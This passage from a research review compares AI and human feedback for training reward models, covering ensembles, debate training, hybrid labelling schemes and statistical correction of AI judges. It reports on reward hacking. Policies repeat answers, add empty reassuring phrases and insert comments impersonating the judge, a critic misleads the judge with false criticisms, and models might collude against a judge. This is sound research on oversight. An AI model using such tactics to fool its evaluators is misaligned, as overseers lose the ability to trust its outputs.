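*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, if the reward models are unbiased, the policy's expected quality approaches the best possible as the ensemble grows. The shortfall is proportional to 1/√n for n reward models, so halving it takes four times as many models. But reward models in an ensemble often come from the same base model, and averaging doesn't remove the mistakes they share.

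Using different model families doesn't guarantee independent errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* asked four small models, from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, whether each answer to a mathematics problem was correct, and averaged their log probabilities for "Yes".

Averaging the logarithms of the evaluators' probabilities gives a sceptical evaluator extra influence. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.68, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a probability of only 0.29. The reward rose more smoothly than with one evaluator, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy again found ways of writing that most evaluators approved even when the solution was wrong. With a single evaluator, it had learned to repeat its final answer and add empty phrases such as "the only logical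 conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

Ensembles also take more compute to train or run. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions that need less, such as several output layers on one shared model, or a single reward model made by averaging the parameters of several. These versions may work less well, because Afrin and Shihab cite evidence that ensembles work better when their members already differ before reward-model training. Models that share most of their parameters have less opportunity to differ.

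### Retraining the reward model

Retraining the reward model on the policy's latest responses keeps it up to date, but helps only if the labeller can recognise the policy's new mistakes. Each round also requires new labels. At the prices Banerjee and colleagues estimated, 10,000 new pairs would cost about $13,000 with human labels and $100 to $200 with AI labels.

Updating the evaluator during training isn't enough to prevent reward hacking if the evaluator learns nothing new about correctness. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* compared two evaluators, a frozen copy of the starting model and the policy itself as it trained. Accuracy was similar with both. In a longer run where the policy evaluated itself, it still learned to exploit the evaluator.

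### Training with a critic

In debate, an opponent argues to the judge against each answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems whose work is too hard for the judge to check alone. The opponent may be able to point to one faulty step that the judge can verify, even if the judge couldn't have found it.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems. The policy began slightly below that level but soon overtook it, so a weaker model was supervising a stronger one. The problems had known answers, but in the debate and RLAIF runs the researchers used those answers only to measure results.

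In the RLAIF baseline, the policy wrote a solution and the judge decided whether its final answer was correct. In debate, the same policy also played a critic, which argued against the solution before the judge decided. The researchers sampled eight verdicts each time. If six favoured the solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Both roles could reason privately first, and a penalty discouraged critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. After training, a developer would keep only the solver's first response.

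The researchers tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and about 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. It is more informative here than accuracy, because if 75% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything is 75% accurate but can't tell a good solution from a bad one.

In the baseline, reward rose throughout training while the judge became less reliable. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With debate, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. A policy trained with verifiable rewards, based on the known answers, reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that policy and the baseline's peak.

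The baseline policy learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its responses contained these comments, and by 60%, almost all did. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In debate, the solver didn't develop this behaviour, although it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem faulty.

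### How strong is the evidence for debate?

Debate's two-point lead in peak accuracy is less certain than the reported probability of 99.9%. The calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which Kenton and colleagues acknowledge makes it overconfident, and it uses only three baseline runs and four debate runs. They consider debate's lasting accuracy more important than its higher peak, because a developer without true labels wouldn't know when to stop training.

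Slower training might explain some of that stability. The researchers used a learning rate four times lower for debate, and only half of each batch trained the solver. But when they paired solvers and critics from different stages of training, neither seemed to improve much after about 40% of the run, and accuracy still didn't collapse. A baseline with the same learning rate would give a cleaner comparison.

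Critiques helped more when the judge was weaker. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning privately and limited its visible answer to fewer than 50 words, the baseline policy exploited it sooner. One critique slowed the decline in accuracy, and a rebuttal from the solver slowed it further, leaving accuracy almost as high as in debate with the normal judge. The arguments were often poor, with the critic inventing quotations and the solver answering in bold and capital letters.

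Other ways of helping the judge did no better than the RLAIF baseline. Showing it two solutions and asking which was better led to faster reward hacking, and making the solver write short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy. In preliminary tests, a critic that didn't train alongside the solver gave results similar to the baseline or worse. Kenton and colleagues also cite a best-of-n experiment in which critiques improved accuracy but optimising the critic added little, so it's unclear how much the critic needs to learn.

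The critic could exploit the judge as well. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every debate because the judge favoured long arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that accuracy collapsed in these runs. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but a critic may need more than that to explain a subtle mistake.

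In most runs, the critic's prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but this instruction didn't keep it honest. It often confirmed them early in training but rarely did by the end, because it earned more reward when the judge rejected the solution. Another test suggests that the judge limited what honest criticism could achieve. When its reward was based on true labels, the critic learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the right verdict.

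Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), which also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. In that experiment, the solver became more accurate, but the critic increasingly misled the judge with false criticisms. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models. They point out that the Qwen3 model in the other experiment could already solve most of its problems, and they think this led Wells and colleagues to limit its reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues also expect the critic to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it, so the disagreement is smaller than it first appears.

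Accuracy can rise even while the critic misleads the judge. Suppose false criticisms cut the judge's acceptance of correct solutions from 90% to 20%, and of wrong solutions from 40% to 5%. Training still favours accuracy, because a correct solution receives 0.15 more reward on average than a wrong one. But the difference was 0.50 before, so the policy now has a much weaker signal to learn from.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) identifies two conditions for debate to succeed when it is used only to help a judge score answers, without training. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims rather than just summarise them. The first condition fits DeepMind's finding that weaker judges benefit more from debate. It also suggests that debate adds little when the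 policy knows no more than its judge.

Debate also takes more training steps, requires extra text for each problem and makes the software more complicated. It depends on both sides trying to win, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that already misaligned models could cooperate to fool the judge.

Mathematics may be an easy case, because a critic can point to a step that is definitely wrong. A judge has less to check in a dispute over whether an essay is insightful. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest testing such tasks with small models and using a stronger judge in place of known answers. That judge would also need to be checked, because policies can learn to mislead it too, as they did in the experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues.

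## How do combinations of human and AI feedback compare with either alone?

When a policy learns to mislead its judge, developers need an outside check, and people are the obvious choice. But human feedback is slow and expensive to collect, so developers who combine it with AI feedback have to choose which judgements to ask people for. Few experiments on these combinations compare them with both human labels alone and AI labels alone.

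### Pooling the labels

The simplest combination puts human and AI labels in one dataset. Lee and colleagues tried this on summarisation. They sampled summaries from the RLHF and SFT policies, used PaLM 2 Large to generate AI preferences, and trained a reward model on the human and AI labels together. Raters preferred the resulting policy to the SFT baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for a policy trained on human labels alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. At equal length, the figures were 61% and 67%. The experiment did not include a new AI-only policy, but a policy trained on AI labels alone had also scored 71% in the main comparison.

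Mixing the two kinds of label probably brought no improvement because the reward model learns a compromise between them. Suppose that, when two responses are equally good, people pick the longer one 55% of the time and the AI labeller picks it 65% of the time. In an equal mixture, the longer response wins 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, its reward is then 0.41 higher than the shorter one's, twice the gap of 0.20 from human labels alone. Extra labels also reduce random error, but OpenAI's 92,000 human comparisons may have left little random error to remove.

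Lee and colleagues suggest two other combinations that they did not test. A developer could train with AI labels first and then collect human labels on the improved policy's responses, or could use far more AI labels than human ones.

### Dividing the work by topic

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used human labels to teach a model to be helpful and AI labels to teach it to be harmless. People supplied 135,296 comparisons and a model supplied 182,831, so about 43% of the labels were human. The only human guidance on harmlessness came from 16 short written principles (the "constitution") and a small number of worked examples.

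The method has two stages. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answers harmful requests. When asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommends an app. The researchers then prompt the model to criticise its answer under a randomly chosen principle and rewrite it. The new answer explains that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy. A pretrained model learns to imitate the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.

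In the second stage, the newly trained model writes two responses to each harmful prompt. An AI labeller chooses the less harmful one according to a principle, and its probabilities serve as soft labels. When the labeller reasoned before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, and policies trained on them gave more extreme responses. The researchers therefore limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which keeps the target difference in reward between the two responses below about 0.41. A single preference model learns from both these labels and the human labels for helpfulness, then supplies the reward for training the policy.

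Crowdworkers compared the finished models in live conversations. They rated the constitutional models as more harmless than models trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, without a great loss of helpfulness. But the comparison put the human-label models at a disadvantage. The people who labelled their training data had chosen the more harmless response, which was often evasive. For the final test, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer a response that explained its objection over an equally harmless but evasive one. The test therefore penalised evasiveness that the human labels had often rewarded. The human-label models also started from a pretrained model, whereas the constitutional models started from the first stage's output.

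These differences may not explain the whole result. Lee and colleagues used harmlessness labels from the same Anthropic collection, and AI labels still did better on a test that did not penalise evasion. But neither study compares AI labels with human labels collected under the newer instructions.

Bai and colleagues did not train a model on AI labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, so their experiment doesn't show how much the human helpfulness labels contributed. They also saw signs of reward hacking. With too much training, the constitutional models became overly harsh or added stock reassurance to most replies, telling users "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

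Developers have since described different ways of dividing the work between human and AI feedback. Anthropic still uses a constitution to revise training examples, while Han and colleagues at Meta relied on experts' labels for both helpfulness and safety. Outsiders can't tell how much human data the leading companies use for each purpose.

### Sending people the likely mistakes

If an AI labeller gets most pairs right, human effort is best spent on the rest. The difficulty is finding them. *RLTHF* describes a method that uses a reward model's scores to do this:

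1. GPT-4o labels every pair.
2. The researchers train a reward model on a random quarter of the labelled pairs.
3. For each pair, they subtract the score of the response that GPT-4o rejected from the score of the one it chose. A large positive margin means that the reward model agrees with the label. A negative margin means that the label conflicts with what the model learned from the other pairs.
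4. They sort the pairs by margin and find where the curve bends sharply near the top. Suppose this happens at a margin of 2. They trust the labels above 2 and flip those below −2 without asking anyone, because the reward model strongly prefers the other response.
5. People label pairs from −2 upwards until they have labelled 4% of the quarter.
6. The researchers train a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels that look most reliable. They then calculate the margins again and start another round.

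The method had used human labels for 6% of Anthropic's dialogue dataset (roughly 9,700 pairs) after about six rounds, and for 7% of OpenAI's Reddit summary dataset (roughly 6,500 pairs) after about seven. The final reward model then relabelled every pair, and the researchers trained a policy on the new labels with DPO. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred each policy's responses to the SFT model's.

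| Labels used to train the policy | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus randomly chosen human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human labels, after correction | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| All human labels, as collected | 51.0% | 59.4% |

RLTHF did better than human or AI labels alone. Its lead of about two points over the corrected human labels is close to the most that sampling error could produce with 4,000 test prompts. Its nine-point lead over GPT-4o's labels on dialogue is much clearer. No human raters compared the policies.

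The last two rows show a larger problem with the claim that 6% to 7% of the effort matches full human annotation. When the method needed a human label, the researchers took it from an altered version of an existing public dataset instead of hiring annotators. To make that version, they trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed every label that differed from the model's prediction, which was 25% of the dialogue labels and 20% of the summary labels. They then treated the altered labels as the truth.

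The correction seems to have removed mistakes, since it improved the policies trained on the full datasets. But it also makes the labels easier for another reward model to predict, because they all already match one reward model's predictions. New annotators would make mistakes and disagree with one another, so a developer might need more than 6% or 7%. The researchers argue that people with fewer pairs to label would make fewer mistakes, but they did not test this.

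A further experiment helps to explain why pooling failed. With the weaker GPT-4o mini as the labeller, five rounds of RLTHF raised the reward model's accuracy on dialogue from 75.0% to 87.7%. When the researchers neither repeated the human labels nor left out doubtful AI ones, five rounds raised accuracy only to 75.8%, and with no human labels it reached 75.7%. A small number of human corrections had almost no effect when thousands of AI labels contradicted them.

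The method is better at finding inconsistent mistakes than consistent ones. If GPT-4o always prefers a confident wrong answer, the reward model will learn the same preference and give those pairs large positive margins. The method then treats as reliable the labels that people most need to check. Humans do check some of the pairs with large margins, but these make up less than 0.1% of the data, so the check would probably reveal only a widespread problem.

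### Using human examples to guide AI labellers

*Skywork-Reward-V2* used people's judgements mainly to improve a much larger set of AI labels. It collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million after checking them. People verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, under 2% of those kept. The reported pace of annotation implies that they verified only about 80,000 to 120,000.

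The process began with eight rounds of labelling, in which people produced the "human" labels with help from AI. Language models first described each pair, noting the type of task, how objective the choice was and what a good response should contain. Annotators then checked these descriptions and chose the better response. They had to use a search engine to check facts and a language model to run code, but made the final decision themselves.

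In each round, the team trained a reward model on the AI labels and tested it on the human-verified ones. It then retrieved unlabelled pairs similar to those that were difficult for the reward model. The limit was eight new pairs for each pair the model got wrong, and three if it gave the correct choice a probability of 0.7. Several language models labelled the new pairs after seeing similar human-verified examples, and the team combined their labels.

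The team checked the remaining millions of pairs without human annotators, using two reward models, one of which was trained only on human-verified pairs. The team kept many existing labels that agreed with the reward models and sent doubtful pairs to the guided AI labellers.

The team also labelled the human-verified pairs again by four methods and measured how often each agreed with the original labels:

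| Labelling method | Objective choices | Subjective choices |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| AI with human curation and similar human-verified examples | 93% | 84% |

The combinations agreed with the original labels most often, but the test favours them. People made those labels with AI tools, so a similar combination should reproduce them more closely than people working without the tools. High agreement doesn't show that the labels are correct.

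Tests of the trained reward models avoid part of this problem. In one round, filtering new pairs with AI judgements alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points over a reward model trained on the starting data, while human filtering raised it by 2.3 points. Showing the AI labellers similar human-verified examples added 0.9 points compared with AI labelling without them. Human judgement therefore helped more when people applied it directly, but guided AI labelling is much easier to extend to millions of pairs.

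The quality of the human labels depended heavily on the help annotators received. When they saw only the conversation and two responses, their labels raised the reward model's score from 71.0 to 71.4. Adding the AI-written descriptions raised it to 72.1, and the full procedure with search and AI tools raised it to 74.2. Differences between the sets of pairs could alone change the score by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided labels may not be due to the labels.

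The gap between guided and unguided labels grew over eight rounds. A reward model trained with the full method, including reversed labels for pairs the checks had rejected, reached 83.0. The same process without human guidance reached 74.5, and the uncurated data gave 72.2. This is strong evidence that people added something the AI labellers lacked. But the full method also trained on the human-verified pairs, so guidance alone doesn't account for the difference.

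These scores come from reward-model benchmarks, which can be poor predictors of how well a reward model works in training. The team also trained policies with its finished reward models. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 33.2 on four AI-judged benchmarks after supervised fine-tuning, 34.4 after reinforcement learning with an older 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, and 40.9 with the new 8-billion-parameter one. The team did not train policies with the reward model built without human guidance, so the effect of that guidance on a finished policy remains unknown.

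People can also explain their choices. In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had more than 50 annotators rank responses to questions about images and videos and explain their rankings. They wanted to train a reward model that writes a critique before it gives a score. Training it directly on the annotators' short explanations brought no significant improvement, so they had GPT-4o expand the explanations without adding new claims. People still judged what was wrong with each response, while GPT-4o turned their notes into better training text. Annotation remained slow, averaging more than eight minutes for a single question with a long answer.

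### Expert criteria, applied by a model

Experts can also write rubrics for a model to apply. Clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for the 5,000 medical conversations in OpenAI's HealthBench (2025). Once a doctor has written a rubric, a model can use it to score any number of responses.

This works only if the model applies the criteria as a doctor would. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested Google's Gemma-4-31B on 29,511 decisions about whether a response met a criterion, each already judged by two to five physicians. It measured agreement with macro F1, which gives equal weight to performance on "met" and "not met" verdicts and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Gemma scored 0.698 against the physicians, who scored 0.672 against one another. The model therefore agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, though neither score is especially high.

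Two graders can agree with physicians to a similar degree on individual criteria and still give different scores. OpenAI's standard grader for HealthBench is GPT-4.1. Gemma's scores for gpt-oss-120b were 6.9 points higher than GPT-4.1's published scores on the full benchmark, 11.6 points higher on the hard questions and 6.4 points lower on a set of criteria that physicians had agreed on. The physicians' test covered only criteria of this last kind, so it doesn't show which grader is right on the others. Because the difference varies in size and direction, a developer can't correct it by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points.

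In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on expert criteria produces a better policy than training on AI-written ones. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations. In the rubric runs, GPT-4o-mini read all the criteria and gave each response a single score from 1 to 10. The researchers then tested the policies on 1,000 other HealthBench conversations, using the physicians' rubrics.

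| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| AI score with no criteria or reference answer | 23.9% |
| AI comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written criteria, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written criteria | 34.8% |
| AI-written criteria, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Written criteria helped much more than an AI score alone. Criteria written by physicians and by a model worked about equally well, provided the model had seen a good answer. In a related experiment, GPT-4o wrote criteria without seeing a good answer, and they still led to a score of 34.2%, only 0.6 points below the physicians' criteria. This is a good result for AI-written criteria, because the test rubrics came from the same source as the physicians' training criteria.

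The reference answers may have brought some expert knowledge into the AI-written criteria, so the best result may not come from AI feedback alone. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge in both training and the main evaluations. If it judged these tests too, some of the measured gains could come from its mistakes. The experiment has no policy trained on physicians' direct ratings, so it doesn't show whether anything important is lost when a model, rather than a physician, applies the physicians' criteria.

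Other studies find a larger role for people in writing criteria. *RubricBench* (2026), which contains 1,147 difficult pairs of responses with human-written rubrics, found that leading models often put minor details ahead of the main requirements when they wrote their own criteria. A poor rubric can also be worse than none. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), a judge averaged 87.0% on three reward-model benchmarks without a rubric, but only 78.5% with rubrics it wrote itself.

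People also seem better than AI at saying what a response should avoid. *RUBAS* (2026), a study of safety in AI agents, compared a human-revised rubric with versions by GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and a large Qwen model on 200 training examples. The scores followed similar patterns, but the human-revised rubric was generally stricter. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the AI-written criteria about mistakes to avoid made no difference to the trained policy, and suggested that writing such criteria well takes human expertise.

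Criteria of this kind may help limit reward hacking. Mahmoud and colleagues found that such criteria make up 22.5% of those in HealthBench, a much larger share than in the rubrics used for training, and that the effects of reward hacking were smaller when they repeated their analysis with HealthBench.

Researchers now use physicians' criteria for training as well as testing. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses 4,000 HealthBench conversations for training, with Qwen3-32B as the main judge. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a method that starts from the physicians' criteria and adapts them during training. Both studies hold out some conversations for testing, but a policy trained this way may still learn the general habits that HealthBench rewards, which would make its HealthBench score weaker evidence that it would help a patient.

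### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | Human share | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling (Lee and colleagues) | A full set of human labels, plus AI labels | Human labels alone | No gain (71% against 74% over the baseline) |
| Division by topic (Bai and colleagues) | About 43% of labels | Human labels alone | More harmless, but the test penalised a habit that the human labels had taught |
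| Targeting (*RLTHF*) | 6% to 7% of pairs | Human labels alone and AI labels alone | Beat both under an AI judge, using corrected human labels |
| Guidance (*Skywork-Reward-V2*) | Under 2% of pairs | AI labels alone, and human filtering in one round | 83.0 against 74.5 for AI alone on benchmarks; direct human filtering also helped |
| Expert criteria (Gunjal and colleagues) | All the criteria, but none of the scoring | AI-written criteria and plain AI scores | 34.8%, against 32.0% to 35.9% for AI-written criteria and 23.9% for plain scores |

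Only the *RLTHF* experiment compares finished policies with both human-only and AI-only baselines, and its human baseline is partly artificial. There is stronger evidence that human input can improve on AI labels alone than that a hybrid can match careful human work throughout. Well-chosen examples and corrections to doubtful labels added much more than randomly chosen human labels, which added little.

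### What are the human labels for?

Whether an AI label can replace a human one depends on why the developer wanted a person's judgement. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to examine. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, meaning their decision counts because they represent the people the system will affect.

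HealthBench uses physicians mainly as a source of evidence about what a patient needs, because their training gives developers reason to trust them more than randomly chosen people. If a model can reproduce the physicians' judgements accurately, developers lose little by using it for routine scoring. They can also use a small sample of human labels to estimate and correct the average error in the AI labels.

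Measuring public opinion requires a different kind of sample. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that annotators disagreed about which response was better in about 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in another. Some of these disagreements come from mistakes, but others reflect different tastes or values. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) collects three to five judgements per pair and keeps the three that agree most closely. If three people prefer one response and two prefer the other equally strongly, this can make a 60-40 split look unanimous. That is reasonable when the question has a right answer, but it hides the split when the aim is to measure opinion.

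Reversing a quarter of the human labels, as in the *RLTHF* experiment, makes sense if the labels are fallible evidence about which response is better, but if they are votes, it overrules the voters. *Skywork-Reward-V2* gave priority to objective and uncontroversial pairs and discarded those that annotators couldn't decide. Its results are therefore less informative about questions on which people reasonably disagree.

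Authority is the hardest role to give to a model, because predicting how people would decide is different from letting them decide. But hiring people to label data doesn't give them authority either. Coyne argues that annotators have authority only if they are a representative or random sample of the public and developers agree to accept their decisions. Most crowdwork meets neither condition. For an early instruction-following model, OpenAI's researchers favoured annotators who agreed with their own judgements, and wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. These annotators' role was extension, and it would be misleading to present their labels as a public choice.

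Constitutional AI moves part of this decision from the labels to the principles. Bai and colleagues chose their 16 principles informally for research and thought that a wider group should develop them in future. Coyne describes a later version, Collective Constitutional AI, in which a representative group chooses the principles and a model applies them. The group could set the rules without labelling thousands of responses, but the model could still apply them in ways its members would reject. Coyne recommends choosing the role of annotators separately for each part of the task. For example, a developer might ask doctors whether medical advice is correct and ask a representative group how cautious the advice should be.

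## How many human labels can AI labels replace?

When human labels serve as evidence, a developer can use a few of them to correct far more AI labels. The number of human labels this replaces is easiest to work out for evaluation, where the developer wants a single average, such as how often people prefer one model to another. It is harder to predict for training, because the policy has to learn about many different responses from the labels.

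### Correcting an average

More AI labels reduce random error but not bias. If people prefer model A to model B in 50% of comparisons and an AI judge prefers A in 54%, an estimate from 100,000 AI labels will be very precise but about 4 percentage points too high. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the resulting choice for developers between a small human-labelled set with high variance and a large AI-labelled set with bias.

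Prediction-powered inference combines the two sets. The judge labels a large set of comparisons, and people and the judge both label a small random sample. The estimate is then

corrected win rate = judge's average on the large set − (judge's average − human average) on the small set

For example, the judge might prefer A in 56% of comparisons in the large set. On the small set, it prefers A in 57% and people prefer A in 52%, so it overrates A by 5 points. Subtracting those 5 points from 56% gives a corrected win rate of 51%. Survey statisticians have used corrections like this since the 1970s, as Xia, Xia and colleagues note in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026).

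The number of human labels that AI labels can replace depends on how closely the judge's labels match human ones. Suppose the win rate is near 50%, AI labels are unlimited, and the judge agrees with people 80% of the time and errs equally in both directions. If a human label is 1 for A and 0 for B, its variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The difference between the human label and the judge's is 0 in 80% of comparisons, 1 in 10% and −1 in 10%, so its variance is 0.2. The random error in the corrected estimate comes from that difference, so 800 human labels give the same precision as 1,000 would without AI labels.

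A better weighting saves more human labels. In the example above, the judge preferred A slightly more often on the small set than on the large one (57% against 56%), so the small set was probably slightly too favourable to A, and the human figure of 52% should come down. The plain correction lowers it by the full point, which gives the judge too much weight. The best correction multiplies that point by the covariance of the human and judge labels divided by the variance of the judge's label.

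With 80% agreement, people and the judge both choose A in 40% of comparisons, compared with 25% if their choices were unrelated. The difference, 0.15, is the covariance. Dividing it by the variance of the judge's labels, 0.25, gives a weight of 0.6, so the estimate becomes 51.4%. The correlation between the labels is also 0.6. The remaining variance is one minus the square of the correlation, or 0.64 of the original, so 640 human labels are enough. With 90% agreement, the correlation is 0.8, the remaining variance is 0.36, and the developer needs 360 human labels.

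| Judge's agreement with people | Human labels needed, plain correction | Human labels needed, best weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 1,266 | 865 |
| 80% | 800 | 640 |
| 90% | 400 | 360 |

The first row is the most realistic for ordinary conversation. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.34% of human votes on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). At that level, the plain correction is worse than ignoring the judge, and the best weighting saves about one human label in seven. A stronger judge might not agree with people much more often, because people also disagree with one another.

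The number of AI labels matters less than their quality. With ten AI labels for each human one, the developer in the 80% example would need about 673 human labels, and even with unlimited AI labels would still need 640. The judge in that example is unbiased because its errors cancel out. But the developer can't know this without human labels, and confirming that the bias is zero takes as many of them as measuring a bias of 5 points.

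### When the judge is no better than the model

If a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt prove this in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024). They assume that every response is either right or wrong, that the human labels are correct, and that the developer chooses at random which responses people label. They also assume that the correction is right on average and that the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time.

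Dorner and colleagues first prove that no other unbiased method using these labels has less random error than the weighted correction, so the saving depends only on the correlation. They then prove that the squared correlation can't exceed 0.5 when the judge is this weak.

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge's verdicts are also right 90% of the time. The judge is most helpful if it rejects all 100 wrong answers, but then it also rejects 100 correct ones, so half of its rejections are mistakes. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the human labels is 0.44, so the developer still needs about 556 human labels to match the precision of 1,000 human labels without the judge. In general, the judge can make each human label worth at most 2b labels, where b is the share of questions the model gets right. This limit approaches two as the model approaches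 a perfect score.

The saving can be much smaller. On questions with two possible answers, a judge that is wrong on every question the model gets wrong, and on some others, will approve all of the model's mistakes. Adding the judge's labels then makes each human label worth at most 1.125 human labels used alone. Such a judge also penalises models for correct answers to questions it gets wrong itself. Dorner and colleagues simulated improved versions of Claude Sonnet by correcting some of its wrong answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Scoring these versions with GPT-4's answers badly distorted their ranking, although 84% of GPT-4's answers were correct.

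High agreement with the true labels is therefore a poor measure of a judge's value. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge that approves almost everything will agree with the true labels about 90% of the time, but it will give almost no information about which answers are wrong. In contrast, a simulated judge that was correct only 60% of the time but made random errors preserved the ranking of models almost perfectly.

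The theorem doesn't cover the win-rate examples in the table, because agreement of 80% or 90% is higher than the win rate of 50%. At that win rate, the saving is more than half when agreement is above about 85%.

The savings Dorner and colleagues measured were mostly below the theoretical limit. On MMLU, adding AI labels made each human label worth less than two, often much less, except when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts compared chatbot responses, GPT-4's labels came close to doubling the value of human labels for some models but never did. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little. In the earlier studies they review, the gain rarely exceeded 50%, which means AI labels replaced about a third of the human labels. The models in these experiments are now old, but the theorem applies to any judge and model that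 meet its conditions.

A judge stronger than the model it evaluates can exceed this limit. If the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, each human label can be worth up to 2/ε labels, so a judge that makes a tenth as many mistakes could in principle make each human label worth up to 20. Such an advantage is most likely when the developer evaluates a small, cheap model, or when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. Giving the judge a source text or a reference solution may create this advantage.

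The result concerns the number of labels needed to measure a model, not to train one, so it doesn't contradict *RLTHF*, which used human labels for only 6% to 7% of pairs. But it does affect how developers monitor training. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 75% to 73% takes about 7,500 human labels per checkpoint, and a judge no more accurate than the policy could reduce that only to about 5,000. The developer would also need new human labels for each checkpoint, because the judge's bias can differ from one model to the next.

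Another way around the theorem is to accept a small bias. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's failure rate together with the judge's error rates, and restricts those error rates to a range that is plausible given the human-labelled data. This can introduce some bias but reduces random error. The mean squared error, which counts both, was up to about 9% lower than with comparable methods. When responses were grouped by the judge's confidence, it was up to about 30% lower than with the best alternative. Both gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

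### How to divide a budget

Real AI labels cost something, so the best mixture depends on their price as well as their accuracy. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the share of items that a developer should send to the more expensive rater:

share = √( (cost of AI label / cost of human label) · e / (v − e) )

Here v is the variance of the human labels and e is the average squared difference between the judge's score and the human label. If e is nearly as large as v, or larger, the developer should buy only human labels.

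Suppose the judge gives a probability of 0.8 or 0.2 for A and is right 80% of the time, so that e is 0.16 and v is 0.25. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* gives prices of 8.3 cents for a human label and 0.1 cents for an AI label. At those prices, people should label about 15% of the items. Matching the precision of 1,000 human labels then takes about 690 human labels and 4,700 AI labels, which cost $62 instead of $83. If the judge is right 90% of the time, people should label about 8% of the items, and the total falls to $39. Although a human label costs 83 times as much as an AI label, using AI labels reduces the total cost by only a quarter in the first case and about half in the second.

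The developer can save more human labels by sending people the comparisons on which the judge is least certain. To keep the estimate unbiased, each human correction must then count in inverse proportion to its comparison's chance of selection. If a comparison had a one in ten chance of going to a person, its correction counts ten times. Every comparison needs some chance of selection, or the developer will never find the judge's confident mistakes.

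Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this on Chatbot Arena comparisons between GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, and reached a typical error of 5 points with about 40% of the usual budget. But the expensive rater was Gemini 1.5 Flash, not a person, and the cheap one was a small model trained to predict Gemini's ratings. Human ratings may be harder to predict. In a test with human labels on question answering, choosing items by the judge's uncertainty was little better than choosing them at random, partly because that uncertainty predicted the judge's mistakes poorly.

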